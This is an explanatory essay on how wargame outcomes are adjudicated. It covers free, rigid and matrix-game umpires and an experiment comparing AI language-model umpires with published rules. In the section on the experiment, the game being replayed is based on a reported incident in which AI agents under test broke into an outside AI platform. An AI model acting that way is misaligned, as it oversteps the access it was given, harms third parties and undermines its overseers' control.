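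The main advantage of a free umpire is that he can give a player credit for an idea that no table covers. If a player floods the enemy's headquarters with false alarms, the umpire can decide that its staff would have missed the next real attack. He can also take account of tired gunners, a nervous ally or a commander with a reputation for bluffing.

Pellegrino pointed out that expert umpires' unwritten rules can differ dramatically because their experience does. Suppose Blue protects its convoy with small uncrewed boats that listen for submarines. An engineer who has watched such boats succeed in trials might let the whole convoy through, while a retired submariner who has never encountered one might treat them as a nuisance and sink two ships. The success of the same plan therefore depends on who is umpiring.

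An umpire's experience is a better guide to some wars than to others. Before 1914 the German and Russian general staffs each used a free wargame to test a campaign in East Prussia much like the one that opened the First World War there, and they drew similar conclusions. According to Schuurman, one explanation for the German victory at Tannenberg is that the Germans based their preparations on the lessons of their game and the Russians did not. If so, the free umpires on both sides got something right about the campaign. But they were judging armies they knew well, on ground they could study, and many of them had trained for this kind of campaign. No umpire has comparable knowledge of a war between fleets armed with modern missiles, or of a nuclear crisis that goes wrong. Pellegrino warned that cognitive biases affect both umpires and players, especially in unfamiliar situations.

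Free adjudication therefore tends to favour plans that make sense to people in the umpire's profession. In the Prussian army this was partly intended, since officers who acted independently needed to share a way of thinking, and an umpire who rewarded sound Prussian tactics helped to teach it. Pleasing the umpire could also matter outside the game. Schuurman notes that in later decades a wargame could ruin an officer's career almost as a real war could. The umpire's preference is a problem when an army uses free adjudication to find out whether its tactics are obsolete, because the umpire may mark down the plan that would have shown that they are.

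An umpire who looks for a plausible result each time may also bias outcomes against rare events. Suppose a convoy has one chance in ten of losing nearly all its ships. Dice would produce that disaster in about one game in ten, but an umpire may choose a loss of one or two ships in every game because that is easier to defend. Players would then learn that a risky crossing is fairly safe, and that a weaker side never gets the lucky break it needs. The umpires of the Japanese rehearsal for Midway made this kind of choice when they cancelled an improbable hit on a carrier. They had good reasons, but an umpire who did it every time would remove rare events from the game.

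Free judgment is also more exposed to pressure than a printed table. In *Your boss, players and sponsor*, Downes-Martin (2012) names all three as people who can damage a game. A working group he chaired later advised against letting sponsors act as umpires.

### Is the umpire a player?

An umpire has great influence over a game even when nobody pressures them. Downes-Martin made this the central point of his 2013 article on adjudication. He gave two main causes for the unreliable results of games that explore new problems, as opposed to games that teach officers about well-understood ones.

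The first cause is that designers treat umpires as impartial controllers when, according to Downes-Martin, they are the dominant players. An umpire counts as a player because his decisions shape what happens every turn. Blue and Red choose their moves, but the umpire decides what those moves achieve and so what situation both teams face next. He may have little choice when he has a good table or plenty of experience to go on, but he has a great deal on a new problem, where several very different rulings would be defensible.

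Other accounts of umpiring support this. In Jones's free-form games, the control group does a player's job by making decisions for every country that has no team. Weuve and colleagues point out that an "act of nature" in a wargame, such as a storm, may come from a table of random events or from a deliberate choice by the control staff, and the two look the same to the players.

A Cold War game that the political scientist Reid Pauly described to the 2022 forum shows how much can depend on such a choice. It was one of the few games he studied in which players used nuclear weapons. The Red team, representing the Soviet Union, had written an order for a pre-emptive strike as a contingency, and the umpires had the strike go ahead without letting Red decide whether to give the order. Red's players said afterwards that they could not think of anything else to do, but that with more time they might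 have decided differently. One participant at the forum thought the umpires should have asked Red first, because drafting such an order is much easier than giving it. If he was right, the umpires, perhaps without noticing, made the most important decision in the game themselves.

Umpires influence the outcome of a game even though they have no side and nothing to win, and so are arguably not players in the full sense. Their impartiality is a reason to trust them more than one would trust Red to rule on Blue's attack, but it does not reduce their influence. An impartial umpire can still rule that an attack sinks three ships where a colleague would have ruled that it sinks one.

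Downes-Martin's second cause is the choice to make the players' decisions the game's main output. The first cause makes this a problem, because players are responding to situations that umpires have created. Suppose the umpire sinks three of Blue's six supply ships, and Blue postpones its landing because half the fuel is gone. Blue might have gone ahead if the umpire had sunk only one ship, so the sponsor could be wrong to conclude that the navy would postpone the landing in a real war.

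This diagnosis suggests that analysts should study the umpires as they study Blue and Red, instead of treating their rulings as neutral background. They should also make the players' reasons the main output. If Blue's commander explains that he will not land with less than four days' fuel, the sponsor can use that reason whether the submarine sinks one ship or three, whereas the decision to postpone applies only if it sinks three.

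Pellegrino told the forum that anyone who focuses on what the umpires produce rather than on what the players decide has an "eye on the wrong ball". On this view, a game is valuable because players have to make hard choices against a live opponent, and the rulings only have to be plausible enough to give them something to decide about. The forum's report similarly attributes the real power of wargames to the players' deliberations and the range of outcomes they identify.

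This reply works only when the players would have made the same choice after any plausible ruling. If Blue's staff forgets to ask about fuel however many ships arrive, the game has exposed a weakness in the staff, and the exact number of ships hardly matters. But the decision to postpone the landing depended on the ruling, so the reply fails there. Analysts can sometimes check for this dependence by asking players what they would have done after a different result, although the answers will be less reliable than decisions made under pressure.

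Relying on stated reasons is also risky. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* observes that people are very bad at explaining why they made their decisions. The surviving records of RAND's two games contain no explicit moral argument against using nuclear weapons, yet the article infers from the social scientists' restraint that moral intuition influenced them. That inference is disputable, since self-interest could also explain why nobody launched. If it is correct, though, an analyst who recorded only the players' stated reasons would have missed one of the main causes of their decisions.

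## Outcomes set by argument in matrix games

In a matrix game, players have to say why a move should work before anyone decides whether it does. Engle dates his invention of the method to 1988, when he published his first article on it. According to Hayes (1999), in *Matrix gaming newsletter*, Engle was an American psychiatric social worker and wargamer who wanted one player to be able to play an entire country. People told him that only a system based on numbers would work.

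Wargame Developments (2019), a group of wargame designers, explains in its handbook why Engle did not take this advice. Other designers put a number on everything they considered relevant and tried to make the numbers interact. Engle thought this approach was complicated and boring, and that it missed the intangible parts of a nation, such as its culture and beliefs. In the 1950s, RAND's social scientists had made a similar complaint about the mathematicians' Cold War game.

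Engle instead compiled a set of verbal cues, which he called the matrix, starting from the philosophy of Immanuel Kant. It included Ambush, Fatigue, Fear, Love, Shame, Supply Lines and Weather Effect. He took from Hegel the idea that an argument and a counter-argument lead to a synthesis. Players worked the cues into arguments with three parts: an action, its result, and up to three reasons why the result should follow. A general in Spain might order a forced march to Madrid and argue that his troops will arrive because the weather is fair, they have rested and he knows the route. In February, after a hard battle, the first two reasons would be very weak, and the umpire would set a low chance of success.

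Cue words did not stop players from giving bad reasons. Balagan's *Proposed Argument Format for Engle Matrix Games* includes a sample argument for marching Napoleon's army to Austria, in which the cue "Victory" produces the reason "I always win!" Balagan asks players to take their reasons from the briefing or from arguments that have already succeeded, so that the reasons stay closer to the facts of the game. On that page, "matrix" means the players' shared picture of the game world, but Engle now uses the word for the scenario, including its maps, characters and central problem.

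### One move, from argument to result

*Practical Advice on Matrix Games* (Mouat, 2020) recommends a version in which a team, on its turn, states one thing that happens and gives reasons why it might. The other teams can then give reasons why it might not. If nobody has a good objection, the move succeeds automatically. Otherwise someone sets a chance of success, and a dice roll usually determines the outcome. Mouat allows only one action per turn because the choice shows what the team considers most important.

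Suppose Blue needs fuel for its landing and argues that a neutral country beside the strait opens its port to Blue's tankers. Blue gives three reasons: it sent the country aid after an earthquake last turn, the port is short of business, and the government distrusts Red. Red replies that most voters want to stay neutral and that the country buys most of its gas from Red. The umpire, whom Mouat calls the facilitator, accepts all five reasons as equally strong, so Blue's net score is plus one.

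In most recreational matrix games, a player proposing a move rolls two six-sided dice, adds one for each good reason in favour and subtracts one for each good reason against. The move succeeds on a total of 7 or more. If the reasons in favour outnumber those against by one, the player needs to roll at least 6, which happens on 26 of the 36 possible rolls.

| Net score | Roll needed | Successful rolls out of 36 | Chance of success |
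|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 9 or more | 10 | 28% |
| −1 | 8 or more | 15 | 42% |
| 0 | 7 or more | 21 | 58% |
| +1 | 6 or more | 26 | 72% |
| +2 | 5 or more | 30 | 83% |
| +3 | 4 or more | 33 | 92% |

In the middle of this table, one more accepted reason greatly increases a move's chance of success, adding 17 percentage points at a net score of minus one, 14 at zero and 11 at plus one. Suppose Blue rolls a 6 and just succeeds. If Red had also pointed out that the harbour was too shallow for loaded tankers, the net score would have been zero and the same roll would have failed.

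The umpire can change the odds just as much by deciding what counts as a reason. Mouat warns that players often reword a reason to gain another point, or list many trivial ones. He suggests counting two or three weak reasons as one and a compelling reason as two. If the umpire gave the gas supply two points, Blue's chance would fall from 72 to 58 per cent.

A move with a net score of zero has a 58 per cent chance of success. Mouat calls this a "narrative bias" because it favours moves that advance the story. Groups that want a 50 per cent chance can count only half of the sevens as successes, using dice of two colours to tell which half. Three of the six rolls that total 7, plus the 15 higher rolls, then give 18 successes out of 36 possible rolls.

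After Blue's success, the open port becomes what Mouat calls an established fact. Blue can cite it next turn as a reason why its landing will have enough fuel. Red cannot argue that the port never opened, though it can argue that a dockworkers' strike now closes it. If Blue had failed, Red's objections would have explained why, for example that the government gave in to its voters. In Engle's shortest version of the rules, an action that fails can never happen in that game, so one bad roll would have closed the port to Blue for the rest of it.

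Matrix games allow some secrecy even though players argue in front of one another. A player who wants to plant a booby trap or swap real blueprints for fake ones can write the argument down and hand it to the umpire. It stays hidden until something in the game reveals it. However, the other players cannot object to a move they don't know about.

### Plans with many reasons

A plan does well under the two-dice rule if its team can list several separate reasons for it. The reasons can include factors that few tables cover. For example, a player can argue that the enemy's troops have low morale because they have gone months without pay. Any player in a matrix game can raise such a factor, whereas in free adjudication it might count only if the umpire happened to think of it.

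Adding up reasons works fairly well when each one makes success more likely by itself. Blue's earthquake aid and the government's distrust of Red both give that government a motive to open the port, and either could be enough. The method works badly when the reasons are conditions that must all hold. Suppose a raid needs clear weather, a reliable guide and an unguarded gate, and the team has an 80 per cent chance of getting each. The chance of getting all three is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 per cent. A team that presents them as three reasons for success scores plus three and gets a 92 per cent chance, or automatic success if nobody objects. An alert opponent could point out how much might go wrong, but a weak plan would still have gained points for having more requirements.

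The method also favours plans that build on earlier successes. Mouat gives such arguments an automatic bonus because they continue the story. A team that finds a move too risky can first use a turn to prepare for it. Blue could send engineers to improve the harbour and then cite their work as a fourth reason, which would raise its chance of success from 72 to 83 per cent. However, the preparation might fail, and Red would have a turn to do something else.

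Players sometimes have to prepare for an unlikely outcome with earlier arguments. In Mouat's example, a crowd of unarmed protesters takes on trained police, and players can reasonably assume that the police would win. A team that wants the protesters to win must first argue that they are very numerous, have weapons or are unusually devoted to their cause. This requirement stops a player from putting a chain of unlikely events into a single move.

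The handbook from Wargame Developments recommends matrix games for campaigns, especially political ones, but not for the details of a battle. Designers therefore usually combine them with simple combat rules. In the convoy example, players might argue over whether the neutral port opens but use a table to find out how many tankers the submarine sinks on the way there.

### Who sets the odds

Matrix games differ in who decides a contested move. In *What is a Matrix Game?*, Engle and Hale-Evans have another player set the number that the dice must reach. Engle writes that in the oldest version of the rules, several players could propose different things to happen next. Each player rolled for his own argument and dropped out if the roll failed, and the last argument left came true.

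Mouat lists five methods for contested moves, and the simplest is to let the umpire decide. This can keep a training game in line with research or doctrine, and it helps when the players know little about the subject. But the game may seem scripted, and players who think the umpire decided the outcome regardless of what they did may learn little from their own decisions.

Another method is for everyone to talk until they agree. Mouat likes the idea but says it can take a long time even among professionals, with no guarantee of agreement. He finds it faster to agree on a probability and then roll dice. For technical questions, such as whether a certain cyberattack is possible, a panel of experts can decide or set the odds, provided they explain their reasons. He would not ask the panel how a government will respond to a threat, because he believes research shows that role-play predicts such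 responses better than experts do.

The fourth method is the two-dice rule, which Mouat used constantly for years. It is quick, and players can easily see how a reason changes the odds. His main objection now is that one person usually weighs the reasons, which makes poor use of what everyone in the room knows. He prefers estimative probability for serious policy and analytical games.

Some officials refuse to roll dice because they associate them with children's games. Mouat thinks they are wrong, but he also describes ways to vote instead. In a show of hands, the most senior people should vote last so they do not influence their subordinates. Cards marked "agree", "disagree" and "not sure" give more information than a show of hands. If a move passes narrowly with many "not sure" votes, he treats its effect as slight and assumes few people care about it. If it passes narrowly with few "not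 sure" votes, the issue is probably divisive, and an opponent could exploit the backlash. In the port example, Red might use a close vote to argue for protests at the docks next turn.

Voting can make a likely result certain. If every voter privately gives a move a 60 per cent chance, a majority vote will pass it every time, although it should fail in four games out of ten. Dice, which Mouat prefers, avoid this problem, but free umpires can make the same mistake by always choosing the most plausible result.

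### Estimates on cards

In estimative probability, everyone hears the arguments and then, without discussion, chooses a card showing their estimate of the move's chance of success. They reveal their cards together. Mouat wants everyone present to take part, including people with no role in the game. The umpire combines the estimates and rolls percentage dice, which give a number from 1 to 100. If the combined estimate is 60 per cent, the move succeeds on a roll of 60 or less.

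The cards require numbers because words such as "likely" mean different things to different people. Mouat (2025) points out in *Dice, Risk & Adjudication* that there is no adjective that most people take to mean a 30 per cent chance of success. He also advises umpires always to state the chance of success, because people perceive a 70 per cent chance of success differently from the equivalent 30 per cent chance of failure.

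He justifies collecting the estimates separately with research on crowds, especially a popular book by James Surowiecki. A group can judge better than its members if they know different things, think independently and have some way to combine their views. Suppose an admiral looks at Blue's argument and says, "Eighty per cent, surely." A lieutenant who was thinking of 50 may now say 70, and the average will partly count the admiral's opinion twice. Revealing their cards together prevents this, because the lieutenant has already committed to 50.

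This keeps people from being influenced by one another's estimates, but they can still be influenced by the arguments they have all just heard. A false claim that nobody challenges could raise the estimate on every card, and a skilful speaker might do the same. Dstl's *Beyond the Matrix* (2023), a presentation from the British defence ministry's research laboratory, warns that the cards may reinforce group-think.

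Suppose five people estimate the chance that the neutral port opens, and their cards show 10, 50, 60, 60 and 70 per cent. The mean is 50 per cent. The median, the middle card when they are in order, is 60. If the person who chose 10 had chosen 50, the mean would have risen to 58 but the median would still have been 60.

The median helps small groups most. Changing one card from 50 to 10 lowers the mean by eight points in a group of five, but by less than one point in a group of fifty. Epstein reports that the 2023 edition of Mouat's guide recommends the median for groups of under about twenty for this reason. The 2020 edition also suggests the mode, the most common card, because it is quick to find, but a group of five may choose five different cards and so have no mode.

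The median also limits what a competitive player can gain by choosing an extreme card. Mouat asks players to step out of their roles when they estimate, but he knows some will vote for their own side. If necessary, he stops them from estimating their own moves and watches their direct opponents. The median offers less protection when players act together. If one of the two people who chose 60 had also chosen 10, the median would have fallen to 50.

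However, the person with the most extreme estimate may be the best informed. If only the person who chose 10 knows how shallow the harbour is, the median gives that knowledge almost no weight. Mouat suggests briefly discussing extreme estimates once the cards are on the table. This would let that person explain, but a second round of estimates after the discussion would no longer be independent.

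Recording every card preserves information that the median loses. Five people who all choose 60 produce the same median as the group with one card at 10, but an analyst should treat the two cases differently. Epstein reports that Mouat regards the spread itself as an insight in analytical games. If the sponsor's plan depends on the port, a wide spread gives them a reason to find out how deep the harbour is and what the government has promised Red. Agreement is less informative, because it may only mean that everyone made the same assumption.

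### Sepinsky's case for debate

At CNA, which runs 10 to 20 wargames a year for the US military, designers have turned the matrix game into a more general style of adjudication. Sepinsky described it to the 2022 forum in a talk called "Leaving the Matrix Behind", which Burns and colleagues summarise. Experts debate what the players' moves would achieve until they reach a compromise, while players explain and defend their intentions. Sepinsky wants the process open to all players, so that nobody has to accept a result from a "black box". He thinks debate is a better way to weigh the likely outcomes than dice alone.

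He recommends this style for games with few players. One obvious reason is that debate takes time. Mouat aims for turns of no more than 30 minutes, which gives each of six teams five minutes to present a move and have it settled. At that rate, the 683 orders that umpires received per move in the Naval War College's Global 14B would have taken 57 hours.

Sepinsky also recommends debate for new topics, such as future technology, where nobody knows which numbers a model would need. Debate can reveal connections that no existing model includes and follow a small tactical event through to its strategic consequences. He would also use it when there is no time to build a model or when a "good enough" answer is the best available. The neutral port meets several of these conditions, since no table gives the chance that a government will change its policy. But for a missile attack on the escorts, designers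 can at least start from test data.

His case depends on three assertions: wargames exist mainly so players can build a shared story of what might happen, players' mistakes in predicting their own decisions limit the story's accuracy more than crude models do, and experts can compromise on a plausible outcome.

The claim about shared stories gives debate the most support. Players who have heard why the port opened know which pressures might close it again and can plan around them. The claim about players' errors is a good reason not to take a year building a combat model, but it doesn't favour debate over other quick methods. If errors in rulings matter so little, a simple table and a die would do nearly as well and take less of the experts' time. Sepinsky also told the forum that the story's accuracy matters because the story drives the players' decisions. An inaccurate ruling can therefore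 cause some of the error that he attributes to the players.

Compromise can also produce a result that nobody believes. Suppose one expert thinks Red's submarine will fail to find the convoy, while another thinks it will find the convoy and sink all six ships. They might settle on three. But if the uncertainty is about whether the submarine finds the convoy, losing three ships may be less likely than losing none or all six. The experts would do better to agree on the chance that it finds the convoy and then roll dice, much as Mouat advises groups to seek agreement on the odds.

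Sepinsky acknowledged that teams submit moves that do not match one another, leave out necessary detail or fail to make their priorities clear. He blamed this mostly on players' limited knowledge and stressed the need to choose the right players. His hardest cases involved cyber operations, space, and intelligence and surveillance. He asked what would happen to forces in the field if an enemy took down a constellation of satellites, and he thought such effects needed careful study and better models. This limits his advice to use debate where no model exists, because experts who don't know what losing the satellites would do cannot settle the question by arguing.

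## How much the method changes the result

An invented example shows how the choice of method can decide which of two plans looks better. Blue has to get six supply ships past Red's submarine in a strait. Under plan A, small uncrewed boats enter the strait first, playing recordings of a supply ship's engines, and the real ships cross without escorts while the submarine chases the boats. Under plan B, the ships cross at night with two warships as escort. Suppose plan A would get the ships through 70 per cent of the time and plan B 45 per cent, though nobody would know these figures in a real wargame.

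A rigid umpire looks up both plans in a table. It gives plan B, a convoy with two escorts, a 65 per cent chance of success, which is too high because the table's designers used data from deep water, where sonar works better. The table has no entry for decoys, so plan A gets the 30 per cent for ships without escorts. A semi-rigid umpire starts from the same figures, but adds ten points to plan A for the decoys and takes ten off plan B because the strait is shallow, so plan A gets 40 per cent and plan B 55. A free umpire, a retired submariner, has often seen escorts drive submarines away but has never seen a decoy like this. He gives plan A 40 per cent and plan B 60.

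In a matrix game with the two-dice rule, Blue gives three reasons why plan B should work: it will be dark, the escorts can attack the submarine, and a similar convoy got through in an exercise last year. Red objects only that the submarine is already in position, so plan B has a net score of plus two and an 83 per cent chance of success. Blue gives two reasons for plan A: the decoys sound like supply ships, and a submerged submarine can't see what is making the sound. Red replies that no navy has tried this in war and that the real ships will have no protection, so plan A has a net score of zero and a 58 per cent chance of success.

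All four methods have now ranked the worse plan first. But suppose a former submarine commander who knows the strait takes over as Red's player. He points out that last year's exercise took place in deep water and that darkness makes no difference to a submarine that hunts by sound, and the umpire strikes out both reasons. He adds that echoes from the shallow seabed will confuse the escorts' sonar. Plan B is left with one reason for it and two against, and its chance falls to 42 per cent. He also attacks plan A, but his arguments are no better than the previous player's.

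| | Plan A (decoys) | Plan B (escorts) |
|---|---|---|
| True chance, by stipulation | 70% | 45% |
| Rigid | 30% | 65% |
| Semi-rigid | 40% | 55% |
| Free | 40% | 60% |
| Matrix game, ordinary opponent | 58% | 83% |
| Matrix game, well-informed opponent | 58% | 42% |

The well-informed opponent has corrected the table's error about escorts in shallow water, so the better plan now ranks first. His knowledge does less to correct the estimate of plan A. The echoes would also make it harder for the submarine to tell a decoy from a ship, but this is a good argument for Blue, so he has no reason to mention it. Opponents in a matrix game have a motive to expose overestimates of each other's plans but not underestimates.

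Different numbers would have produced a different winner. If the designers had tested decoys and added them to the table, the rigid umpire could have ranked the plans correctly however well anyone argued. The free umpire's mistake is still realistic. *Composing Effective Environments for Concept Exploration in a Multi-Agency Context* (Mitchard and Ng, 2010) draws on research into expert decisions to warn that experts generally fail to notice when their expertise no longer applies. Mitchard and Ng ran matrix games for Australia's defence research organisation, and they advise umpires not to rule out a course of action just because it seems unlikely, for instance because it would be unlikely in the umpire's own culture.

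### Looking for a fair comparison

To find out how often real results change in this way, researchers have to adjudicate the same moves by different methods and keep everything else the same. Epstein found no earlier study that did this, and nobody appears to have published a controlled comparison that used human umpires.

The way organisations run wargames makes such a comparison difficult. According to Burns and colleagues, the Naval Postgraduate School had run 92 games since 2009 and usually built a new adjudication tool for each. Two of its games with different methods would also differ in their scenario, players and purpose. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) lists the umpires among the things that are very hard to control in a game with human players. League and Dawson, analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, think a full set of experiments would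 be too large for even a well-funded human game.

The U.S. Army War College recently changed its adjudication method without running an experiment to compare the old and new methods. According to an article from the college (2026), its earlier games about China had strict rules and produced mixed results. A few classes then tried a simpler game in which teachers decided the outcomes with the help of a language model, and the teachers judged it a success. But the college had also changed the rest of the game, so the new adjudication may not be the reason.

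The trial does show how a new umpire can change what players get credit for. The teachers asked the language model to recommend an outcome but gave it no criteria. It judged the plans on their balance of risk and decisiveness, how well they combined different kinds of forces, and how they involved allies, criteria that resembled what the college teaches. Under such an umpire, Blue might improve plan B's chances by inviting an ally to supply one of the escorts, even if that made no difference to the submarine.

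*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, an earlier AI umpire that turns the players' plans into a story of what happens next. Its output is partly random, so no two runs match. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) reports its later use in a game with six human players, but studies the players' AI assistants rather than the quality of Snow Globe's rulings.

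### One move under two methods

Epstein's experiment replays recorded moves instead of playing every game again. The moves come from a game about a real incident in July 2026, when AI agents taking an OpenAI test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Seven characters, including the AI company, the investigators and a regulator, argue over what happened and what anyone can prove. A game has six turns, each representing a month. The nine recorded games had 42 moves each and differed in the dice rolls and in what the characters accepted as proof of the agents' intentions.

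Every move comes with a stated chance of success and a list of reasons for and against. The published rules turn the stated chance into a target for a 20-sided die:

target = (100 − stated chance in per cent) ÷ 5, rounded, + 1

A stated chance of 60 per cent gives a target of 40 ÷ 5 + 1 = 9 on a twenty-sided die. Twelve of the twenty faces show 9 or more, so the formula on its own gives players exactly the chance they claimed. The rules then add a modifier to the roll, which is the number of reasons for the move minus the number against, capped at three points either way, plus or minus any points for the team's resources. Each point makes one more face a success or a failure, so it changes the chance of success by five percentage points.

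The formula explains the earlier example, in which a move succeeded under the published rules on a roll of 10 but failed under free adjudication by an AI system, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| | Target | Added to the roll | Rolls that succeed | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The player's claim alone | 9 | 0 | 9 to 20 | 60% |
| Published rules | 9 | 2 | 7 to 20 | 70% |
| Gemini, ruling freely | 12 | 0 | 12 to 20 | 45% |

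The two umpires' odds differ by 25 percentage points, but they reach different outcomes only on a roll from 7 to 11. Umpires can therefore disagree about the odds of many more moves than the number of reversed outcomes suggests.

Epstein compared the published rules with three other methods. Under the semi-rigid method, an AI umpire started from the rules' numbers, could adjust them within limits and had to give its reasons. Under the free method, the umpire chose the target itself and treated the player's stated chance as one more claim. The AI umpires were Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5. Under the panel method, four AI systems from different companies each ruled freely, and the median of their odds decided the target.

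Combining the panel's rulings took care, because an umpire can reach the same odds with different targets and modifiers. On one move, the four systems set targets of 11, 12, 14 and 17. The system that chose 11 added 3 to the roll and the one that chose 17 added 9, so both rulings required a roll of at least 8 and gave a 65 per cent chance of success. Epstein first took the median target and the median modifier separately, but dropped this rule because it could produce a combination that no member had given. The panel's final version works out each member's odds and then takes their median.

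Because the players followed a script, nobody could answer an objection or raise a new one. Every AI umpire read the listed reasons, but no player with relevant experience, such as a former submarine commander, could rebut them. The experiment therefore compares fixed rules with an umpire's judgment of a matrix-style game, but does not measure what live argument between players adds.

### Umpires who disagree with themselves

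An AI system can give different answers to the same question, so some outcomes change even when the umpire and the method stay the same. To measure this, Epstein had Opus and Gemini rule on the moves again with the same dice rolls. He calls the share of outcomes that changed the noise floor. It is zero for the published rules.

| Umpire | Semi-rigid | Free |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 2.9% | 15.9% |
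| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.1% | 13.5% |

Across 378 moves, Opus reversed about 11 of its own outcomes on a second run when it started from the rules and about 60 when it ruled freely. Both AI systems saw the same information under either method, so the difference comes from who sets the starting number. The finding that a fixed starting point makes rulings steadier is fairly secure, because neither system was steadier under the free method in any of the nine games. The second runs took place six weeks after the first, so updates to the AI systems may have caused some of the reversals.

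The umpires became more consistent through more than copying the rules. When they ruled semi-rigidly, Gemini kept the rules' target on 93 per cent of moves and Opus on 16 per cent, but Opus contradicted itself less often.

Comparisons between two umpires have to account for the noise floor, because even two copies of the same umpire disagree. When Opus and Gemini both ruled freely, they disagreed on 17.5 per cent of outcomes. Epstein puts the rate expected from noise alone at the average of the two noise floors, about 14.7 per cent here, which leaves 2.8 points for any real difference between the systems. Under the semi-rigid method they disagreed on 7.7 per cent of outcomes, 3.3 points above the expected rate for that method. He does not regard either difference as secure with only nine games.

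Replacing the rules with an AI umpire that ruled freely changed 12.4 per cent of outcomes with Opus and 11.6 per cent with Gemini. Only the AI umpire varies between runs in this comparison, so Epstein subtracts half its noise floor. This leaves a lasting difference from the rules of 4.5 points for Opus and 4.9 for Gemini, which means a little over half of the changes are noise. When Opus ruled semi-rigidly, it changed 5.0 per cent of outcomes, of which 3.6 points were above the noise. Gemini changed 4.8 per cent, but its 1.7 points above the noise could be chance.

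A researcher who wants to know whether free umpires systematically favour certain plans should look at the 4 or 5 points that remain after removing the noise. The players in a single game experience the whole 12 per cent, because losing a convoy affects their game even when the cause is an umpire's inconsistency. For them, that inconsistency is one of the drawbacks of free adjudication.

Epstein's "rigid" rules are also unusual because they base the target on the player's own estimate of the chance of success. A player who says 80 per cent instead of 60 gets a target of 5 instead of 9, which raises the chance of success by 20 percentage points whether or not the estimate is reasonable. Most rigid wargames use tables that don't depend on such estimates. When the AI umpires ruled freely, their targets were only weakly related to the players' estimates, and the panel's were hardly related at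 all. Some of the outcomes may therefore have reversed because the free rulings ignored the player's confidence, not because they used judgment in place of rules. An experiment that used a combat table as the rigid method might find a larger or smaller difference.

### The same number of successes

The AI umpires changed many individual outcomes but had less effect on the total number of successes. The next table splits each umpire's changes from the published rules by direction.

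| Umpire | Successes out of 378 | Failures that became successes | Successes that became failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published rules | 271 | | |
| Opus, semi-rigid | 258 | 3 | 16 |
| Gemini, semi-rigid | 279 | 13 | 5 |
| Opus, free | 280 | 28 | 19 |
| Gemini, free | 251 | 12 | 32 |
| Panel of four | 279 | 24 | 16 |

The panel's 40 reversals raised the number of successes by only eight. Gemini, ruling semi-rigidly, reached the same total with fewer than half as many reversals. An organiser who checked only the success rate would see no difference between these two umpires and would miss most of the panel's changes.

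Epstein concludes that changing the umpire redistributes the successes but leaves their total about the same. This fits the panel and Opus's free rulings well, but it fits Gemini's free rulings less well, because nearly three quarters of Gemini's changes went against the player and the success rate fell from 72 to 66 per cent. When Opus ruled semi-rigidly, 16 of its 19 changes also went against the player. A success rate can therefore reveal some kinds of bias, but umpires may disagree even when the rate stays steady.

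Even when the number of successes stays the same, it matters which moves succeed, because moves are rarely interchangeable. Suppose one umpire rules that Blue's fuel convoy gets through and Blue's propaganda campaign fails, and another rules the reverse. Blue has one success in both games, but it has fuel for its landing only in the first.

The chances of success calculated under the rules were also much higher than the players' own estimates, averaging 74.3 per cent compared with 58.5 per cent. No umpire had used any judgment at that point, so the extra 16 points came from the arithmetic. The most likely explanation is that counting reasons raises the odds by itself. A player who says 60 per cent has presumably already considered the reasons for and against, and a rule that then adds points for those reasons counts them twice.

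Reasons alone probably can't explain the whole gap. The rules allow at most three points for them, worth 15 percentage points, and it is unlikely that every move earned the maximum. This is an inference, because Epstein does not separate the points for reasons from the points for resources. A designer could test it by running the same moves through the formula again without the resource points.

The AI umpires also gave the moves high chances of success when they ruled freely, averaging between 67 and 77 per cent, although nothing required them to add a point for each reason. The experiment cannot show whether the scripted players were too modest or the umpires too lenient, because nobody knows how often these moves should have succeeded.

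### Whether the panel's disagreement gives a warning

Mouat treats the spread of people's cards as informative, and Epstein expected the same of his panel's estimates. He predicted that the panel's outcomes would differ from the rules more often when its members disagreed, but they did not. The panel reversed 9.1 per cent of the rules' outcomes when its members' estimates were close together, 10.9 per cent when they were moderately spread and 10.5 per cent when they were far apart.

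This is a weaker test of Mouat's advice than it may seem. Epstein checked whether a wide spread predicted disagreement with the published rules, but a panel may disagree with a rule because the rule is bad. He did not run the panel a second time, so he could not check whether a wide spread predicts that the panel will contradict itself. Four AI systems may also disagree for different reasons than a room of officers, where one officer may know a relevant fact that the others don't, such as the depth of a harbour.

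The AI systems also seemed unlikely to report doubt. Each panel member reported its confidence in every ruling, and anything below 0.4 would have counted as "not sure", but the lowest confidence in any of the 1,511 rulings was 0.56. Mouat's voting cards rely on people admitting when they don't know, so an organiser who replaced the voters with these systems would probably lose that information.

### How many rulings a finding rests on

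A change of umpire matters most if it changes what the sponsor learns. The original game produced four findings, and Epstein traced each to the rulings that could affect it. He then worked out how many of the nine games would still support each finding under each AI umpire, assuming the players made the same moves.

| Finding | Rulings it rests on | Games supporting it under the rules | Range across the AI umpires | Second runs that changed the count |
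|---|---|---|---|---|
| A condition on releasing future AI agents comes into force | 190 | 9 | 9 | 1 of 4 |
| The AI company gives outside investigators more access | 76 | 3 | 2 to 3 | 2 of 4 |
| New AI agents resume their predecessors' work | 15 | 6 | 6 to 9 | 4 of 4 |
| Investigators name a weakness they share with the sceptics | 11 | 8 | 7 to 8 | 1 of 4 |

The finding about the release condition depends on a total accumulated over about 21 rulings per game, so a success on one move can offset a failure on another. Every AI umpire's first run supported this finding in all nine games, and only one second run failed to support it, in a single game. The finding about new agents depends on a single move that players attempt once or twice per game. That move succeeded in all nine games under the panel and in six under the rules. When the same AI umpires ruled again, the count changed every time,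 rising once and falling three times.

Epstein advises anyone who runs such a game to count the rulings behind each finding before worrying about the quality of the umpire. This is easy to do from the game's records. In the earlier example of a navy that postpones its landing after losing three supply ships, the sponsor's conclusion rests on a single ruling about a submarine, so it would be worth asking a second umpire about that ruling before buying more escorts.

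However, the number of rulings behind a finding does not fully explain how often it changed in Epstein's results. The finding about the shared weakness rests on only 11 rulings, the fewest of all, yet it changed in only one of the four second runs, no more often than the finding that rests on 190. It may depend on a move that nearly every umpire considers likely to succeed, or the dice may have shown very high or very low numbers when the players tried it. A finding that rests on few rulings is easier to overturn, but the margin by which those rulings passed also matters. Epstein offers his rule as a hypothesis because it comes from only four findings.

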